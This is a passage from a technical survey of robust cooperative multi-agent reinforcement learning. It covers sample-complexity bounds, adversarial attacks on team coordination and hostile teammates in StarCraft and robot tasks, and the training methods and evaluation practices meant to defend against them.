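| Shi and colleagues, 2024 | Transitions of each joint action | $S H^3 D \prod_i A_i / \eta^2$ |
| Jiao and Li, 2024 | Takes over with a fixed probability | $S H^3 D \sum_i A_i / \eta^2$ |
| Gai and Shi, 2026 | Transitions averaged over teammates' actions | $H^9 d^3 / \eta^4$ |
| Wang, 2026 | Transitions of each joint action | $S A_* H^5 D^4 / \eta^4$ |

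The product in the first row grows exponentially with the number of robots. Three robots with five actions each have 125 joint actions, and ten robots have almost ten million. Jiao and Li (2024) replaced the product with a sum in *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning*, but only for the case where nature picks the worst next state with a fixed probability. $D$ uses that probability in place of $\sigma$.

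*Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) also removed the dependence on the number of states by describing each agent's situation with $d$ features. However, it solves a different problem, in which nature perturbs transitions averaged over what the teammates might do. Suppose a teammate's coin toss leads to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0, and nature may move half of the total probability. If nature acts after the toss, the two outcomes are worth 0.5 and 0, an average of 0.25. If it acts on the average, it can move the good state's entire 50% chance to the bad state, which reduces the value to 0. Averaging can therefore make the agents more cautious at the same $\sigma$.

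*Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) avoids the product of the agents' action counts without changing the original problem. The agents play repeatedly in each state, and the simulator draws a batch of next states for the joint action they choose. Every agent learns from the same batch, so the algorithm doesn't have to sample every joint action. However, the bound depends on higher powers of the other quantities. With 25 steps, $\sigma = 0.1$, $\eta = 1$ and five actions per robot, Wang's bound is smaller than the 2024 bound only when there are at least ten robots.

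These numbers are all too large to be practical training budgets. On a 10×10 grid, three robots and three landmarks have $10^{12}$ possible arrangements. With the same settings, the 2024 bound comes to about $2 \times 10^{19}$ samples. He and colleagues trained their teams with 250,000 steps, but without a guarantee. Shi and colleagues also proved a lower bound with $A_*$ in place of the product, so the hardest games of this size need almost $10^{18}$ samples whatever the algorithm. Practical methods rely on real tasks being far more regular than those games.

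The guarantee also has two limitations for a team. All four results cover a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator recommends a joint action and no agent gains by deciding in advance to ignore the recommendations. Robots that choose their actions independently may have no mediator. An equilibrium can also give the team less reward than it could get. If both robots fetch small boxes, neither gains by going to the heavy box alone, although they would get more reward by going together.

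Learning without a simulator is harder still. Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction*, constructed games in which every algorithm keeps making serious mistakes, because the perturbed dynamics can lead to states that never occur in training. For instance, robots that practise on a dry floor can't learn how to move through an oil spill. Zheng and Lin (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation*, proved a similar impossibility result and then assumed that the worst state has a value of zero. Under that assumption, the robots don't have to visit the spill to learn its value. The assumption suits tasks that end in failure when something goes wrong, but not tasks in which the robots must recover.

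## Attacks on coordination and teammates that turn against the team

Most of the perturbations described so far also exist for a single agent. Others exist only for teams, because the harm depends on which agent the adversary disturbs and when. If robot 2 misses a turn while the three robots are far apart, the others are hardly affected, but if it stops in a doorway with robots 1 and 3 right behind it, all three are stuck. An adversary that may change a single action in a 25-step episode can choose from 75 combinations of robot and time step. If it may change two actions, it can choose from 2,775 pairs of these combinations.

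### The Wolfpack attack

A team that trains with faults in one agent at a time learns to help the faulty agent. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, designed an attack on that help. In StarCraft, it might send a marine the wrong way and then stop the units that would have shielded it. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker picks one agent at random and replaces its action with the one that minimizes the team's estimated value $Q_{\text{tot}}$.
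2. It estimates which teammates would react most to this.
3. Over the next few steps, usually three, it replaces the actions of those teammates in the same way.

To find the teammates in step 2, the attacker computes how much value the first replacement destroyed, $\Delta Q = Q_{\text{tot}}(s, a) - Q_{\text{tot}}(s, \tilde{a})$, and imagines one learning step that would reduce this loss:

$$\tilde{Q}^j = Q^j - \alpha\, \frac{\partial\, \Delta Q}{\partial Q^j}.$$

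It then converts each teammate's old and new action values into probabilities and picks the $m$ teammates whose probabilities differ most, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose two teammates each value attacking at 2 and retreating at 1, which gives attacking a probability of 73%. If the imagined update raises the first teammate's value for attacking to 3, the probability rises to 88% and the divergence is 0.08. If it raises the second's only to 2.1, the divergence is 0.001, so the attacker targets the first. No agent learns during the attack, because the attacker uses the imagined update only to guess which teammates would come to help.

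The guess depends on how the algorithm combines the agents' values. VDN, a simpler relative of QMIX, adds them up, so the derivative is the same for every teammate and doesn't show which ones are helping. Lee and colleagues still report similar results with VDN, which suggests that the training doesn't depend heavily on this step.

In QMIX, raising one agent's value never lowers the team's value, $Q_{\text{tot}}$, so the replacement action that minimizes $Q_{\text{tot}}$ is the one with the lowest value in that agent's own Q-function. Earlier attacks already used this action, even though QMIX's estimates for bad actions are unreliable.

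The remaining choice is when to begin. A Transformer, a neural network for sequences, learns from stored games to predict the next states and observations. From these predictions, the attacker estimates $D_l$, the total value that an attack would destroy if it began $l$ steps from now. It attacks immediately with probability

$$\frac{e^{D_0/T}}{\sum_{l=0}^{19} e^{D_l/T}}.$$

If an attack now would destroy 2 units of value and an attack at any of the next 19 steps would destroy 1, the probability of attacking now is 28% at the default temperature of $T = 0.5$. It is about 5% at $T = 10$, close to a random choice among the 20 steps, and almost 100% at $T = 0.1$. Very low temperatures made training worse because the team faced attacks only at a few particular moments.

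The budget is the number of attacked steps, $K = K_{\text{WP}}(t_{\text{WP}} + 1)$, where $K_{\text{WP}}$ is the number of attacks per game and $t_{\text{WP}}$ is the number of follow-up steps. In the battle with eight marines a side, one attack with three follow-up steps uses four steps and can change ten actions, one at the first step and three at each of the others. An attack on one agent at a time changes only four actions in as many steps. The extra changed actions don't fully explain the damage, because attacks on randomly chosen teammates at random steps did less harm. The paper requires $m < \lfloor (n-1)/2 \rfloor$ for a team of $n$, but its default of $m = 3$ for eight marines fits only if "$<$" is replaced with "$\le$".

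The matching defence, WALL, takes a QMIX team that has had 1 million steps of ordinary training and trains it for another 3 million steps under attack. The attacker uses the team's current value function, so it changes along with the team and needs no policy network of its own. After each round, the algorithm updates the team and then the Transformer.

Across six StarCraft maps, ordinary QMIX won an average of 98.7% of games without an attack, 78.6% under random attacks, 69.6% under an earlier attack on one agent at a time, and 39.4% under Wolfpack. WALL averaged 93.4% under Wolfpack. In one recorded game, WALL's unattacked units moved up to protect the attacked ones. The test attackers came from training runs with other random seeds, so the team hadn't faced them in training, but they weren't tailored to its weaknesses.

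### Hiding half the team from the other half

In May 2026, the same group published an attack that doesn't use value estimates. The interaction-breaking framework of Lee and colleagues, or IBAL, splits the team into groups $G_1$ and $G_2$ and tries to remove the influence of one on the other. It measures influence by mutual information, $I$, which says how much one quantity reveals about another and is zero if they are unrelated:

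$$I(o'^{\,G_1}, a^{G_1};\, a^{G_2} \mid \tau) = I(o'^{\,G_1};\, a^{G_2} \mid a^{G_1}, \tau) + I(a^{G_1};\, a^{G_2} \mid \tau).$$

Here $o'$ is the next observation and $\tau$ is the history so far. The first term on the right is large when the actions of $G_2$ show up in what $G_1$ observes. In cooperative navigation, robot 2's last action affects the inputs that give its relative position but not those that give a landmark's. The attacker scores every input this way and sets the $L$ highest-scoring ones to zero. In practice, this hides each group from the other. When one group is a single marine and the other is its seven teammates, the marine loses 35 of its 80 inputs, five for each teammate.

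The attacker also replaces the actions of $G_1$ with those that reveal least about the actions of $G_2$. A network predicts the actions of $G_2$ with and without the actions of $G_1$ as input, and the attacker picks the action that changes the prediction least. For marines, this usually means retreating. The theory behind this half of the attack is weak. If agents act independently given the complete history, the actions of $G_1$ add no information about those of $G_2$ once that history is known, so a perfect predictor would rate all actions equally. Any differences must come from gaps in the predictor's information, prediction errors or traces of the attack in the training data.

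The budget consists of the size of $G_1$ (at most half the team), the number of blanked inputs, and the probability of replacing actions at a given step. The minimum probability is $1/K$, where $K$ is the largest allowed size of $G_1$, so at this minimum the attacker replaces at most one action per step on average. On three smaller maps $K$ is 1, so the probability is 1 and the attacker controls one unit throughout the game.

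Training continues for 10 million steps from a pretrained QMIX team. Each episode begins with a random group of zero to $K$ agents. Whenever the team's success rate is at least 80%, the algorithm multiplies the upper limit on the replacement probability by 1.1, until the limit reaches 1. The algorithm also keeps retraining the networks that estimate mutual information.

The table shows each defence under the attack it trained with.

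| Win rate | Wolfpack: QMIX | Wolfpack: WALL | Interaction-breaking: QMIX | Interaction-breaking: IBAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three marines a side | 31.0% | 90.8% | 0% | 78.3% |
| Three stalkers against three zealots | 84.4% | 99.8% | 6.2% | 91.7% |
| Five mixed units a side | 39.8% | 92.2% | 3.1% | 78.7% |
| Eight marines a side | 11.4% | 83.6% | 7.3% | 88.4% |
| Nine mixed units a side | 59.2% | 98.8% | 18.8% | 91.3% |
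| Ten mixed units a side | 10.4% | 95.0% | 0% | 88.7% |

On every map, the interaction-breaking attack does more damage to QMIX than Wolfpack does, but it also blanks inputs at every step, while Wolfpack acts at only a few steps per game. The IBAL team learned to cope with separation. For example, when the attack drove away the healing unit, wounded units walked over to it and then returned to the fight.

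The attack needs no value function, so it also works on MAPPO. With eight marines a side, MAPPO won 4.7% of games under attack without IBAL training and 95.0% with it. SMACv2, which randomizes the units and their starting positions, was harder. In three SMACv2 battles with five units a side, QMIX won between 5% and 11% of games under attack, and IBAL won between 33% and 50%.

The earlier comparison of blanking with FGSM and Gaussian noise may have used the interaction-breaking attack, although the paper describes it as a test with one ally disabled. The win rates it gives for blanking, 88.4% and 88.7%, are the same as those under the interaction-breaking attack, while the paper's full results for a disabled ally are 87.0% and 92.7%.

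### Faults at the moments that matter

*Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains teams to cope with malfunctions such as a stuck motor or a corrupted controller. Its method, MARTA, adds two learners to the team, called the Switcher and the Adversary. At every step, the Switcher either does nothing or picks one agent to malfunction. If it picks one, the Adversary chooses that agent's action, either at random or to do as much harm as possible.

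Each malfunction costs the Switcher $c$, so it maximizes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r_t + c \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{an agent malfunctions at step } t]\big)\Big].$$

The Switcher benefits from a malfunction only if it lowers the team's expected return by more than $c$. Suppose a malfunction lowers the expected return of a team of cars by 0.5 points on an open road and by 5 points at a crossing. With $c = 2$, the Switcher triggers malfunctions only at the crossing. With $c$ near zero, it triggers them everywhere, and the team becomes too cautious. In a traffic game, the trained Switcher concentrated on crossings, entrances and exits.

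A suitable $c$ is hard to guess because it depends on the scale of the rewards. A variant called MARTA-B instead sets a maximum number of malfunctions and adds the number remaining to the Switcher's state, so the Switcher can save some for later.

During training, the agents propose their normal actions and the Adversary proposes a faulty action for each agent. The Switcher receives both sets and selects which actions the environment carries out. The team and the Adversary learn with the same algorithm, such as QMIX, while the Switcher uses soft actor-critic, and all of them learn from one shared buffer. Mguni and colleagues prove that a version of this training with tables or linear functions converges, but the proof doesn't cover neural networks.

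MARTA raised QMIX's final return under malfunctions by 114.9% with three marines a side and by 9.3% with eight. The gains were 44.6% in a food-gathering game, 21.4% in a pursuit game and 11.1% in the traffic game. These relative gains don't measure how well the team performs in absolute terms. The test faults struck with a fixed probability at each step, so the results also don't show how the team would do against a trained Switcher. Learned timing did help in the pursuit game, where a team trained with the Switcher did much better than one trained with randomly timed faults.

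### A teammate under hostile control

Wolfpack and MARTA interrupt an agent for a few steps. An attacker may instead take over an agent for the whole episode, and the other agents don't know which one it controls. Engineers call it a Byzantine failure when a component behaves arbitrarily in this way.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, treat the hostile agent's identity as something to infer. In a Bayesian game, each player has a hidden type. Here $\theta^i = 1$ means that agent $i$ is hostile and $\theta^i = 0$ that it is loyal. The types stay fixed for the episode, and at most one agent is hostile. With $H$ for the history of observations and actions and $\hat{\pi}$ for the hostile policy, the loyal agents solve

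$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid H)}\Big[\min_{\hat{\pi}} V_\theta(s)\Big].$$

Replacing $p(\theta \mid H)$ with the prior $p(\theta)$ gives the objective that the paper attributes to earlier methods, which train policies to handle hostile teammates in general without ever updating the probability that a particular teammate is hostile.

Suppose two robots play 20 rounds, choosing each time between the heavy box, worth 10 points if both lift it, and the small one, worth 3 points, which robot 1 can lift alone. Robot 2 has a 10% chance of being hostile, in which case it never lifts; otherwise it always does. If robot 1 relies only on these odds, it tries the heavy box every round because that averages 9 points, and it earns nothing if robot 2 is hostile. If it also learns from robot 2's behavior, one refusal proves that robot 2 is hostile, and robot 1 can switch to the small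 box and earn 57 points over the remaining 19 rounds.

EIR-MAPPO trains a network to predict which agents are hostile from each agent's history, using the true labels that the simulator provides during training. The agents' policies receive this prediction as an extra input. The hostile policy learns faster than the loyal ones, which keeps it close to the worst case.

Li and colleagues prove that, as time goes to infinity, inferring agents' types does at least as well as relying on the prior, because beliefs converge to the true types. Beliefs converge this way only if a hostile agent behaves differently from a loyal one. A patient attacker could lift the box 19 times and let go on the twentieth, when the box is full of glass, and robot 1 would have no evidence against it until then.

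The 2024 experiments trained a new attacker against each frozen team and had it take over each agent in turn. EIR-MAPPO did about as well as a defender that knew which agent was hostile. One test used the two-state game from Han and colleagues, where a hostile partner can spoil any action it can predict. The loyal agent can therefore do no better than choose by coin toss, for a return of 50. The StarCraft test was four marines against three, so the loyal marines could still fight in equal numbers after losing one to the attacker.

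Kazari and Dán later tested EIR-MAPPO, in 2026, with five mixed units on each side, so losing one unit leaves the team outnumbered. EIR-MAPPO won 20% of games against attackers trained against it, while a defender that knew each attack and had trained for it won 65%. In tests by Mguni and colleagues, EIR-MAPPO performed about as well as MARTA when the same agent kept malfunctioning, but worse when the fault moved between agents. This fits EIR-MAPPO's assumption that agents' types stay fixed for the episode.

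### When the attacker's aim is unknown too

A hostile agent may be stealing boxes, or it may hold back to avoid detection. The continuum of possible objectives that Kazari and Dán assume covers such cases. To make it manageable, their method, BATPAL, groups attacks by how much harm they do to a reference team trained without attacks. An attack's severity is

$$\eta = \frac{V_{\max} - V}{V_{\max} - V_{\min}},$$

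where $V_{\max}$ is the reference team's normal return, $V$ its return under this attack and $V_{\min}$ the lowest return that the hostile agent can force.

Suppose $V_{\max} = 100$ and $V_{\min} = 20$. An attack that reduces the return to 70 has a severity of 30/80 = 0.375. With four equal levels, the attack belongs to level 2, which covers returns of at least 60 but less than 80. For each level, BATPAL trains the attacker that does the most harm to the current team while keeping the reference team's return within that level's range.

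Each level of attack severity has one attacker network, which controls whichever agent is hostile, so four levels need four attacker networks regardless of team size. Training requires two sets of episodes, one with each team. A logarithmic penalty grows as the attacker approaches the edge of its range. If the attacker still leaves the range, the update disregards the current team and only brings the attacker back. The team learns with MAPPO and receives a network's estimate of which agent is hostile and how severe its attack is.

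This grouping guarantees that a defender trained for the worst attack in level $k$ of $K$ loses at most $k(V_{\max} - V_{\min})/K$ compared with the best response to any attack in that level. In the example, the limit is 20 points at level 1 and 80 at level 4. The guarantee assumes that agents see the full state and that the defender trained for the right level. It doesn't cover the single policy that BATPAL deploys, which has to estimate the attack level.

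On a map with five mixed units a side, BATPAL won 98% of games without an attack, 72% against an attacker that minimized the team's return, and 52% against one that also tried to stay inconspicuous. EIR-MAPPO won 35% and 27% under the same two attacks. Kazari and Dán describe BATPAL as having almost no regret in many cases, meaning it nearly matches a defender that knows the attack. On this map, it came close to such a defender under the first attack (72% versus 75%) but not under the second (52% versus 83%).

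Removing the belief network cut the win rate against the return-minimizing attacker from 72% to 33%. Training with the true type instead of an estimate gave only 34%. Kazari and Dán explain that the estimate reflects how severe the attack is, which is still meaningful when the attack matches none of the training types. A policy that has only seen perfect labels may rely on them too heavily.

### Training without an attacker

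*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) simulates no hostile agent at all. Its method, MIR3, trains the team normally but replaces the reward $r_t$ with

$$r_t - \lambda\, I(h_t; a_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the agents' joint history and $a_t$ their joint action. The penalty is high when what the agents do depends strongly on what they have seen. A robot that always turns left in half of all situations and always turns right in the other half has a mutual information of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If it picks the usual direction only 90% of the time, the value is 0.37. If it always turns left, the value is zero, as it is for a robot that always tosses a coin.

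A hostile teammate influences the others through what they observe. If robot 1 reacts to every movement of robot 2, a hostile robot 2 can lead it anywhere. With the penalty, robot 1 defaults to actions that are usually good and uses its history only when the extra reward outweighs the penalty.

The paper supports this with a lower bound. With $J(\pi)$ for the team's performance without an attack plus its average worst-case performance over all sets of hostile agents, both including a bonus for random actions, it states that

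$$J(\pi) \ge \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[r_t - \lambda\, I(h_t; a_t)\big].$$

The bound is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. If rewards are never negative, neither is performance under attack, so performance without an attack is enough to satisfy the inequality for any $\lambda$. If rewards can be negative, the inequality can fail unless further conditions apply. Suppose two robots lose 1 point at each step unless both press a button, and each presses it 99% of the time regardless of its history. The mutual information is zero and the right-hand side is about −0.02 per step. A hostile robot that never presses the button makes the team lose 1 point at every step. The left-hand side is then about −0.80, even with the randomness bonus of 0.11 in each half of $J$.

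The case for MIR3 therefore rests on its experiments. The penalty needs careful tuning. The best setting was $\lambda = 0.0005$, and larger values ruined performance with and without an attack. This is odd because the penalty should be small at that setting. Four marines with nine actions each can have a mutual information of at most $4 \ln 9 \approx 8.8$, so the penalty would subtract at most 0.44 points over 100 steps in a game where the maximum score is 20. The network that estimates the mutual information is designed to give an upper bound, and it probably overstates the true value by a wide margin. A value of $\lambda$ that works for one task may therefore not suit another.

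### Counting the possible traitors

The main argument for leaving attackers out of training is that there are too many possible combinations of them to simulate. Each of $N$ agents can be loyal or hostile, so there are $2^N - 1$ non-empty sets of hostile agents. A team of ten has 1,023 such sets, of which 10 contain one hostile agent and 45 contain two. If 10 million training steps were spread evenly over all the sets, each would get fewer than 9,800 steps, or about 390 episodes of 25 steps. If training covered only the sets with one hostile agent, each would get a million steps.

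Unknown objectives make the numbers grow faster. With four severity levels, every agent has five possible types, which gives $5^N - 1$ combinations.

| Hostile cases | 3 agents | 10 agents | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hostile agent | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| One hostile agent, four severity levels | 12 | 40 | 80 |
| One or two hostile agents | 6 | 55 | 210 |
| Any non-empty subset | 7 | 1,023 | 1,048,575 |
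| Any non-empty subset, four severity levels | 124 | 9,765,624 | about $9.5 \times 10^{13}$ |

According to the MIR3 paper, methods that prepare for each possible set of hostile teammates practise each one too little, so the attackers they train are weak and the team remains vulnerable to a strong one. Methods such as M3DDPG avoid preparing for each set separately by treating all other agents as hostile, but this makes their policies pessimistic.

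Methods that simulate attackers don't have to train against every possible subset of hostile agents. EIR-MAPPO and BATPAL assume a single hostile agent, so the number of cases grows in proportion to team size. This assumption is reasonable for many threats, since two independent hardware failures in one short episode are rare. The MIR3 paper concedes that training against worst-case attackers may work better when there are only a few cases. But the single-agent assumption doesn't cover an attacker that has broken into the robots' shared software and can take over any number of them.

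Even when many subsets of hostile robots are possible, they overlap. A robot that learns to work around a hostile robot 2 learns something useful for when robots 2 and 7 are both hostile. If the robots are identical and share one network, the number of hostile robots matters much more than which ones they are. Training can then draw subsets at random. In the battle with ten mixed units a side, IBAL allows 385 different subsets of one to four units, and training on random draws gave a win rate of 88.7% under IBAL's own attack. However, IBAL uses one scoring rule for all subsets. Learning a separate worst-case attacker for each of the 385 would take far more training.

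BATPAL's results partly support the diagnosis that the attackers used in training are too weak. Rival defences often did worst against BATPAL's attackers rather than the ones they had trained with. Kazari and Dán attribute this to training that gets stuck at a mediocre attack. They therefore search for attacks at each severity level separately, and the resulting team usually beat the rivals even under the rivals' own attacks.

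MIR3's strongest evidence comes from six StarCraft tasks in which a new worst-case attacker trained against each frozen team. With MADDPG as the underlying algorithm, MIR3 outperformed M3DDPG, ERNIE and two other methods, ROMAX and ROM-Q. With QMIX, it beat ERNIE and ROM-Q; M3DDPG and ROMAX were not tested because they rely on MADDPG's centralized critic. MIR3 also stayed ahead when two of the five marines were hostile. Training a swarm of ten robots took 3% longer with MIR3 than with plain MADDPG, whereas M3DDPG took about three and a half times as long as plain MADDPG. On ten real robots that had to gather in one place, MIR3's reward was 14.29% higher than that of the best competing method.

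Of the four methods MIR3 was compared with, only ROM-Q trains separately for each set of hostile agents. EIR-MAPPO wasn't one of the four, and the main comparisons for WALL, IBAL and BATPAL don't include MIR3. So there is good evidence that MIR3 beats older ways of simulating attackers, but little evidence of how it compares with the newer ones.

A direct comparison of MIR3 and the Bayesian methods would be interesting because the Bayesian methods rely on history and MIR3 penalizes dependence on it. Robot 1 can discover that robot 2 is hostile only by remembering its refusals, and MIR3 discourages robot 1 from acting on that memory. Bayesian agents should therefore have the advantage when a traitor reveals itself early in a long episode. If the traitor behaves well until the decisive moment, its record is misleading, and a robot trained with MIR3 should suffer less because it never relied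 much on its teammate.

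## Testing robustness and its transfer to other perturbations

A team's win rate under attack depends on the attacker as well as the team. Researchers usually choose which attacks to test a new training method against, and often include the one they designed it to resist. Someone deciding whether to deploy a team needs a test that depends less on those choices. Suppose the three robots have trained with observation shifts of up to 0.5, and a warehouse owner wants to know how they will cope with faulty sensors.

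### Freeze the team and measure clean performance

The tester first saves one version of the policy and switches off everything that could still change it, including exploration and any running average that rescales the inputs. If the average keeps updating, it can slowly cancel a constant sensor error during a long test, so the team would seem to tolerate an error that would make it fail in its first minutes of real use. The tester also has to choose the version before seeing any test results, because the best score among many versions is probably partly due to luck.

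The robots then run without any disturbance to give a clean score. Without that score, a useless team that ignores its observations can look perfectly robust. If the robots have a filter or another defence, this test should include it. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) presents a library for testing single agents and reports on 192 combinations of attacks and defences. Some common defences did more harm than the attacks they were meant to stop.

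The tester should also record accidents separately from the reward. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) attack teams that learn under safety constraints. Their attack increased safety violations more than earlier attacks did, while the team's reward stayed close to normal. A warehouse operator who tracked only deliveries might not notice such an attack.

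### Train a fresh attacker

Next, the tester trains an adversary from scratch against the frozen team, with the same budget as in training. Without this step, a team that has only learned to beat a familiar opponent can easily seem robust. For example, Han and colleagues tested their robust team against an adversary from the same training run.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Policies* that testing a policy against the same adversary it was trained on can overstate its robustness. In a simulated two-player game, their adversary beat its victim 87% of the time. After they retrained the victim against this adversary, the adversary won only about 10% of games. But new adversaries trained against the retrained victim won at least as often as the first adversary had before the retraining. The first adversary had made the victim fall without touching it, while the new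 ones lay on the ground and tripped the victim.

Retraining also made victims weaker against normal opponents, which tests against the old adversary couldn't show. A victim retrained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against a normal opponent. Retraining against both worked better, although the normal opponent's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%.

A single newly trained attacker may have trained badly, so the tester should train several from different starting points and keep the most harmful one. A simple gradient attack is a useful check on them. If an attack that searches harder does less damage than a simpler one with the same budget, as happened in Ahmed's path-finding tests, the tester should find out why before trusting either result.

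The attacker also has to take the robots' defences into account. The attacks in the library by Mohan and colleagues receive the policy but not the defence, so they target weaknesses in an undefended network. One defence that did consistently well averages the most recent observations, three by default. An attacker that knew about the averaging could hold the same false shift for three steps, and the average would then contain the full shift.

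### Increase the budget past the training value

The tester repeats the test at several budgets, say 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, with new attackers for each, because a result at 0.5 doesn't show whether the robots would still work at 0.6. The return should never rise as the budget grows, because an attacker with a larger budget can still use every smaller disturbance. If it rises by more than chance would explain, the attackers at the larger budget are too weak.

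Performance can collapse suddenly as a perturbation grows. Lee and colleagues tested their IBAL team in a StarCraft II battle of eight marines a side and reduced the team's starting health. The team won 92.3% of games with 10% less health and 89.8% with 15% less, but only 20.0% with 20% less, so a test that stopped at 15% would have missed the collapse. The game's rules probably explain this. A marine normally has 45 health points and loses 6 per hit, so it dies on the seventh hit after either of the smaller reductions but on the sixth after a 20% reduction.

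Mohan and colleagues summarize such a series of tests by the area under the curve of performance against budget. This makes methods easy to rank, but it can hide a sharp drop in performance. A team that scores 100, 60 and 20 at three evenly spaced budgets has the same area as one that scores 60 at all three. If the real sensor error is close to the largest budget, the second team is a much better choice.

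### Add unfamiliar disturbances and more victims

The tester then applies disturbances that the team didn't encounter in training. For example, robots trained on shifted observations should also be tested with noise from a different distribution, blocked actions and a slippery floor. Otherwise, skill at handling one disturbance could be mistaken for general robustness. He et al. ran a modest version of this step by testing across noise formats, but all the disturbances affected observations.

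A budget of 0.1 may be a distance in one of these tests and the probability of replacing an action in another. One way to compare results across the tests is to adjust each disturbance until it lowers an ordinary team's return by the same amount, say a quarter, and then test the robust team at those strengths.

The number of agents attacked can matter as much as the type of disturbance. Lee and colleagues used an FGSM attack on one random agent at each step with a budget of 0.1, and ordinary QMIX still won 74% of games on average. Guo and colleagues attacked every agent, mostly with a budget of 0.2, and ordinary QMIX won 1.3%. The maps and attack formulas also differed, so the number of agents attacked doesn't explain the whole gap. But a claim that a team "withstands FGSM" means little without the number of agents attacked, the budget, the map and the attack formula.

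Zhu and colleagues derived an upper bound on how much an observation attack can raise the safety cost. The bound grows with the square of the number of attacked agents but only linearly with the attack's budget. The actual damage may grow more slowly, partly because the other agents can compensate.

Zhu and colleagues choose victims at random so that a lucky choice doesn't exaggerate the attack's effect. For a worst-case test, it is better to try every robot, because an average over random victims can hide the team's dependence on a single robot. With three robots, there are only seven possible sets of victims to test.

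### Use several seeds and report the worst results

Training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce very different teams. On one StarCraft map, Lee and colleagues trained several teams with ERNIE and tested them with their health reduced by 20%. The mean win rate was 47.7%, with a standard deviation of 45.2 points. Since win rates lie between 0 and 100%, some of these teams must have won most of their games and others almost none, so the mean doesn't describe either group. Running more test games with a single trained team wouldn't have revealed this variation.

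An average can also hide a single team's rare disastrous episodes. If the robots earn 10 points in each of 95 episodes and lose 50 in each of the other five, their mean is 7, only slightly below their usual 10. Mohan and colleagues therefore include the conditional value at risk, the mean over a chosen share of the worst episodes. For the worst 5%, it is −50 here. A report should give this figure and the worst seed's result beside the overall mean.

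### 82,620 experiments without adversarial training

In the largest study of these questions, *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary teams with MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO for teams whose members differ. They varied 15 hyperparameters (settings chosen before training) one at a time, which produced 34 variants. They trained each variant on 18 tasks with five seeds per task, then tested the resulting 3,060 policies in 27 settings, for a total of 82,620 experiments. The project took about 230,000 GPU-hours.

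The tasks come from four environments: a pair of robotic hands, swarms of drones, road traffic and voltage control in power grids. All the experiments took place in simulators, although the paper calls the environments real-world. Two of the simulators use data from real traffic or power networks.

One of the 27 settings had no disturbance. The others covered 13 disturbances, each tested once for robustness and once for resilience. Six of the 13 affected observations and six affected actions:

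| | Random | Greedy | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Gaussian noise | Gradient attack that changes the next action as much as possible | Adversary trained to lower the return |
| Actions | Random actions | Action with the lowest value or probability | Policy trained to lower the return |

Each of these six types was applied either to all agents, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, or to one agent, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. For actions, $\varepsilon$ is the weight of the disturbing policy $\hat{\pi}$ in the mixture $\varepsilon\hat{\pi} + (1-\varepsilon)\pi$. The appendix gives a different value of $\varepsilon$ for one case, in which the learned policy controls the single agent all the time. In most cases, then, going from all agents to one also doubled the strength of the disturbance. Separating the effect of strength from that of the number of agents would require testing both strengths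 on all agents and on one agent.

The thirteenth disturbance changed settings in the environment, such as the size of obstacles or the demand for electricity. For each policy, the researchers ran 50 episodes with randomly chosen settings and kept the worst result. Keeping only the worst result makes the disturbance look more harmful than it is. If returns follow a bell curve, the lowest of 50 is about 2.2 standard deviations below the mean even when the environment is unchanged. Some of the settings, including the penalty for drone collisions, affect how the simulator scores an episode as well as how the drones fly.

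### Robustness and resilience

Li, Mao and colleagues define robustness as the expected return while a disturbance $u$ continues, averaged over the disturbances in a set $\mathcal{U}$:

$$J^{\text{robust}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{U}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi, u}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

Resilience is the ability to recover afterwards. A new episode starts from a state $s_u$ that the team reached under the disturbance, but the disturbance itself has stopped:

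$$J^{\text{resilience}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{U}}\, \mathbb{E}_{s_u}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=t_u}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_{t_u} = s_u\Big].$$

A team can perform well under perturbation but recover poorly, or the reverse. In one task, two drones flying to separate goals received slightly false observations. They reached the right areas but couldn't hover precisely, yet they recovered well once the observations were accurate again. In another task, two drones coped with more and larger obstacles but did badly in the recovery test, which started them unusually close to the goal. One accelerated too fast and overshot. The paper's appendix mistakenly swaps the labels for these two cases.

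Most of the training methods described so far have been tested only for robustness. A warehouse operator may care more about resilience, because a camera that fails for ten seconds can leave two robots jammed in a doorway long after it starts working again.

### When clean performance is a good guide

Teams that did better without disturbance generally also did better under mild disturbances, but this correlation weakened as the disturbances did more damage. The weakening closely followed the severity of the damage, and the coefficients for that relationship were 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience.

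The pattern was unclear for action disturbances, where the coefficient for robustness was only 0.37. Li, Mao and colleagues attribute this to MADDPG, which handled action disturbances unusually well. Without MADDPG, the coefficient was 0.69.

A designer may get most of the available robustness to small sensor errors by training the team to perform better without perturbations. But this clean performance poorly predicts how a team copes with severe disturbances, and robustness and resilience are only weakly related under those conditions.

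### From one disturbance to another

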